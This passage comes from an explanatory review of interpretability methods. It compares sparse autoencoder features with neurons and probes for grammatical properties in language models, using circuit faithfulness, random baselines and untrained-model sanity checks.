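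A small effect on the control means little unless the intervention could have changed the prediction there. Researchers can check this by training a direction on the control itself and confirming that it works. The control should also be structurally similar to the constructions in the claim, so agreement across a relative clause is a better control than the capital-city task. Testing the interventions on new words and templates guards against directions that fit only the training vocabulary.

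For embedded questions, "I know why the man liked" would make a useful control. Like "I know that the man liked", it still needs an object, but it contains a question word. Swapping values between these two sentences should have almost no effect if the direction marks a missing object, but a clear effect if it marks question words. Swapping in values from "I know who the man liked" would show whether the intervention can change the prediction for the same base sentence at all.

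## Sparse autoencoder features against neurons and simple probes

To train a probe or a DAS direction, a researcher has to name the property beforehand, such as grammatical number or the presence of a gap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites hidden states as a few active features, needs no labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what each feature responds to. A feature that responds to plural subjects may be weaker evidence that the model has this category than it seems. The SAE was not trained to find the category, but the same label might also fit a single neuron or a feature from a model with random weights.

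### How an SAE produces its features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of feature activations fᵢ, most of them zero and none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction vᵢ and adds up the results:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ

Training adjusts both parts on hidden states from ordinary text to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

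The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Solinsky and Pakhomov use a variant that keeps only the k largest activations instead of penalising activity. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M have 32 features for each of the 512 values in a hidden state, or 16,384 in all.

Take an invented hidden state (3, 4.2), with b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The SAE could reconstruct it in two ways:

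| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) at 3 and (0, 1) at 4.2 | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| (0.6, 0.8) at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The single feature has the lower loss, although its reconstruction is slightly inaccurate. If the hidden states of many plural nouns lie near (3, 4), training tends to produce a direction for them. But the loss doesn't depend on grammar or the model's predictions, so any frequent pattern can get a feature.

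### How a feature gets its label

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) labelled each feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly and checking which next-word probabilities changed most when they switched it off. Researchers can also automate the labelling. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a description of each feature from examples. A judge model then used the description to guess which other texts activated the feature, and the accuracy of its guesses was the feature's interpretability score.

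Suppose a feature's strongest examples are "dogs", "senators" and "teachers", all subjects. The feature could respond to plural subjects, to plural nouns anywhere, or to plural nouns for living things. Plural nouns used as objects and plural nouns for nonliving things, such as "rocks", would distinguish these possibilities, but they may not appear among the strongest examples.

Interventions add information about what a feature does. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed plural features from plural subjects, Pythia-70M produced singular verbs. Features for singular nouns had less effect, so the researchers infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

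Even if a feature's label is well tested, the SAE may not have been necessary. Comparing the features with raw neurons tests whether the model's own units isolate the property equally well. A probe on the full hidden state shows how much of the property the features miss. Random features, or an SAE whose directions stay random, show how much of a score depends on learned features. An SAE trained on the activations of an untrained model shows which labels could arise without the model having learned from text.

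### Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

A circuit is a set of model components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for subject-verb agreement circuits, using four sentence types such as "The secretaries near the cars". They trained SAEs on the hidden states, the attention outputs, and the outputs of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network in each layer.

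For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between two verb forms would change if the feature took its value from a sentence with the other subject number. They kept the features with the largest effects, set everything else to its average value, and measured

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the average preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every component has its average value. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the preference with nothing left is 0, faithfulness is 0.75.

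Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neuron nodes were needed to account for half of it. A feature or neuron counts as a separate node at each position in the sentence. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, but it took the removal of hundreds of neuron nodes to do the same.

The comparison is not quite even, because the feature circuits can include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes. Each error node is a vector of 512 numbers, whereas a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also report results without error nodes. Leaving out the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but leaving out those for the hidden states severely disrupted the model.

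They also described one circuit in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Others detect the clause boundary and help carry the number to the end of the clause. The mechanism is plausible, but the circuit's 86 nodes have a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they account for only about a fifth of the model's preference.

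### A different kind of neuron

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison on the same agreement benchmark and found that circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference. The paper's summary figure of roughly 100 neurons refers to the order of magnitude.

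The main change was the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for a single value in a component's output or in a hidden state. Arora, Wu and colleagues used it for a unit inside the MLP, which combines these units to produce its output. Suppose one such unit is active only for plural subjects and adds (2, −1, 3, 1) to the output. A circuit of inner units needs one node to capture this contribution, while a circuit of output values needs four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Arora, Wu and colleagues studied, the output has 4,096 values.

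The inner units are also a more natural choice because each one passes through a nonlinear function separately, which gives it an individual role in the computation that output values lack. Switching from output values to inner units made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second change Arora, Wu and colleagues made was in how they chose the neurons. Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients, which estimates a node's effect from the slope of the model's preference at ten steps between the node's two values. With this method, a small gap remained between inner neurons and SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues closed it with RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed for each input and estimates all effects in one backward pass. They used RelP only to choose the nodes and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

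| | Marks and colleagues | Arora, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Neuron | One value in an output or hidden state | One unit inside an MLP |
| Choice of nodes | Integrated gradients | RelP |
| Components in a circuit | Attention, MLPs and hidden states together | One kind at a time |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 200 for nearly all of it |

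The last row overstates the effect of the two main changes, because the model and the circuit design also differ. The factor of 100 is better evidence, since it comes from a comparison within one model. The result also held in two Gemma 2 models. It is less certain whether inner neurons would do as well in Pythia-70M. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that the gated MLPs of newer models may favour sparse activity, and Pythia's older design has no gates.

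The 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism for agreement, because the attention layers, which keep running outside the circuit, still have to carry information about number from the subject to the verb. The same is true of a circuit of SAE features for MLP outputs, so this limitation does not favour either neurons or SAE features.

Supporters of SAEs argued that their features were easy to label, as well as that they gave small circuits. In Marks and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits as more interpretable than random features. However, the neurons they rated were output values, so a new rating study with inner neurons would be needed to decide whether SAE features keep this advantage. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person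 to interpret easily.

### Parts of speech in SAE features

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with an ordinary probe for parts of speech, using Llama-3-8B and an English corpus with 17 tags. Their SAE has 131,072 features for the hidden states at layer 30. For each tag, they trained a probe on all features and ranked the features by their weights. They then kept the fewest top-ranked features needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the words with that tag. Together, the groups for all tags contain 498 features.

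| Input to the probe | Accuracy | F1 averaged over tags |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, layer 30 | 88% | 0.78 |
| Full hidden state, layer 30 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Input layer | 88% | 0.78 |

The SAE features do no better than the input layer, which has no access to context. The full hidden state at layer 30 does better than both, so the SAE result lacks the gain from context.

Bondielli and colleagues point out that the SAE probe needs only 498 features as inputs, about an eighth of the number of values in a hidden state. This reduction is real, but they used the labels to help choose those features from more than 130,000. A closer comparison would select the 498 best neurons for the ordinary probe in the same way.

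They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task with random tags. The probe reached 54%, and they concluded from the 34-point gap that word identity plays only a minor role. The input-layer result suggests otherwise, since the word vectors alone are enough for 88% accuracy.

In another control, they replaced some or all of the 498 features with random ones. Accuracy fell from 87% to 69% with half replaced, and to 24% with all replaced. The chosen features are clearly better than random ones, but this is an easy baseline to beat. If an SAE of this size activates 100 features on a word, a random set of 498 contains only 0.4 active ones on average (498 × 100 / 131,072), so the probe would often have no active features to use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a fairer control in its tests on sentiment, topic and emotion, drawing all 20 random features from the active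 ones.

A label like "noun" also needs testing on words that are not nouns, because a feature that is active on every word will be active on every noun. On new text from the same corpus, most of the groups were still active on at least 95% of the words they were chosen for, but they often responded to other parts of speech too. In simple sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups found 94% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags they assigned were correct, partly because some features respond to the first word of a sentence.

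Bondielli and colleagues conclude that parts of speech correspond to overlapping groups of features rather than one feature each, and the evidence supports this. They are also careful about determiners, conjunctions and similar categories, which need fewer features than nouns or verbs. These categories contain few words, so a few features for individual words could cover them even if no feature represents the category as a whole.

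### Syntax in Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues think ordinary SAEs tend to learn shallow patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. They train a fifth of the features in their Temporal SAE to stay similar from one word to the next, which should help those features capture topic and meaning. The remaining features can change with every word.

They trained probes on part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger, using 1, 5, 10, 20 or all of the features. The baselines were two other kinds of SAE and a probe on the model's full hidden state. They report large gains over the other SAEs on meaning and context, with little or no loss on syntax.

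An experiment with Pythia-160M replaced the special loss with a simpler one that penalises only changes between neighbouring words. With five features per probe, the score for syntax rose by 0.01, while the scores for meaning and context fell by 0.07 and 0.10. Comparing each word with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour lowered the syntax score by 0.10.

The claim is therefore that a Temporal SAE keeps most of the syntactic information that other SAEs capture, not that SAE features beat an ordinary probe. The results also need a word-form baseline, because Bondielli and colleagues found that the input layer matched their SAE features on the same kind of task.

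### SAE probes beyond grammar

The broadest comparison of SAE probes with ordinary probes is not specific to language structure. According to Bondielli and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 binary classification tasks and found that the probes did not consistently beat simple baselines.

This is unsurprising because an SAE cannot add information to the hidden state and can lose some. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the reconstruction error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. An SAE feature that happens to match the property could still help when labelled examples are scarce. The results on the 113 tasks suggest that this advantage is not reliable in general. It may still hold for a particular grammatical property, but a study that claims it needs to provide evidence.

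### Random features and untrained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much SAE scores depend on what the SAE has learned. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts frozen at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature direction stays random.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with the random starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8.
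- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

| Measure | Frozen baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These small gaps show that a high score on such benchmarks is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot, so it is less random than its name suggests. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 values per hidden state, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 (1/√2,304) with any given feature of the model. Moving it as far as the 0.8 limit allows can raise this to about 0.6. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the cleaner test of whether learned directions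 matter, although its encoder still learns.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found mostly the most frequent features, which suggests that rare grammatical constructions may be especially hard to find with SAEs.

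None of these results is specific to grammar. Korznikov and colleagues say that the probing benchmark covers concepts such as sentiment, syntax and factual recall, but an average over all of them cannot show how well frozen SAEs do on syntax. Running the agreement benchmark with a frozen SAE would measure that directly.

Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. How much this weakens the evidence for a linguistic feature probably depends on how many words the category contains. A random model still gives "the" its own vector, so an SAE could easily produce a feature for "the" that looks like a determiner feature. But it gives "dogs" and "senators" unrelated vectors, so a single feature for hundreds of plural nouns would be much harder to obtain from an untrained model. A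 plural feature is therefore better evidence that the model learned the category if it covers more words and more reliably ignores their singular forms.

### Random circuits of the same size

Circuits need a random baseline too. Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed statistical tests for circuits, which *The Dead Salmons* describes as the existing practice closest to its own recommendations. In one comparison, the researcher draws random circuits with as many nodes as the proposed circuit and compares their faithfulness with that of the proposed circuit. This works like the significance test with 100 random networks, except that the random circuits all come from the trained model.

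If a proposed circuit of 100 nodes has a faithfulness of 0.6 and 30 of 100 random circuits of the same size match that score, the choice of nodes explains little of it. If no random circuit matches it, the choice of nodes matters more than how many there are.

This test is easy to pass for small circuits in a large model. A random set of 200 neurons out of several hundred thousand will usually have almost no effect on agreement, and the faithfulness formula already gives an empty circuit a score of zero. The comparison is harder if the random nodes are all active and come from the same layers and positions as the circuit's nodes. A circuit for another grammatical task would be harder still to beat, because its nodes are known to affect the model's predictions.

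Random circuits would be particularly useful for checking how much of an SAE circuit's score comes from its error nodes. Suppose a circuit of 80 features and 6 error nodes has a faithfulness of 0.60. If the same 6 error nodes with 80 random features reach 0.45, most of the score comes from the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. If they reach 0.05, the chosen features account for nearly all of it.

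Even when a circuit outperforms every circuit in a random sample, other circuits may work equally well, as in the exhaustive searches of toy networks that *The Dead Salmons* cites. The sample would probably miss them because they are rare among all possible circuits. A better way to find them is to search again with the first circuit's nodes excluded.

### SAEs as a tool for discovery

Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs shouldn't be judged by comparison with probes. Marks and colleagues object that earlier methods for studying fine-grained units "demand that researchers begin with the answer". Bhalla and colleagues accept that SAEs may have no advantage over supervised methods for known properties, but argue that SAEs can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for.

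The reply is fair, and examples support it. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped contexts in which Pythia-70M makes similar predictions, then looked for the features behind each group. In one group, where the next word was "to", they found two mechanisms, one for words that can take an infinitive and another for "to" after the object of a verb or preposition. A researcher who had started with a single label for "infinitive" might have missed the difference.

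Their strongest evidence for useful labels comes from a task outside grammar. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women. A person then read the labels of 67 features and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, as high as when they chose the features using labelled data. Removing 55 neurons chosen using labelled data raised accuracy to only 75.5%. But these neurons were again output values, so inner neurons might have done better.

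Bhalla and colleagues used a Temporal SAE to examine a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. Features for formal language and quotations were more active in the rejected answers, which led them to discover that the rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for the preferred ones. The finding is correct, but comparing the lengths directly would also have revealed it.

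For discovery, an SAE should be compared with other methods that work without labels, such as inner neurons, principal components, clustering or an SAE with frozen random directions. A probe is the wrong baseline because it needs the label in advance. Each method should supply the same number of candidates, and the people or models who label them should not know which method produced which. The researcher then tests every label on new sentences, including minimal pairs, and counts how many are confirmed. An SAE has an advantage in discovery if it yields more confirmed findings for the same effort.

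Researchers can also measure what a method misses if they know what there is to find. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 5 verbs and 77 occupations that can each be subject or object, which gives 159 combinations of a word and a role. An SAE with separate features for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object has found something about sentence structure, while one with a single feature for "actor" has found only the word. Counting how many of the 159 combinations each unsupervised method recovers would test whether the claim of discovery holds for grammar.
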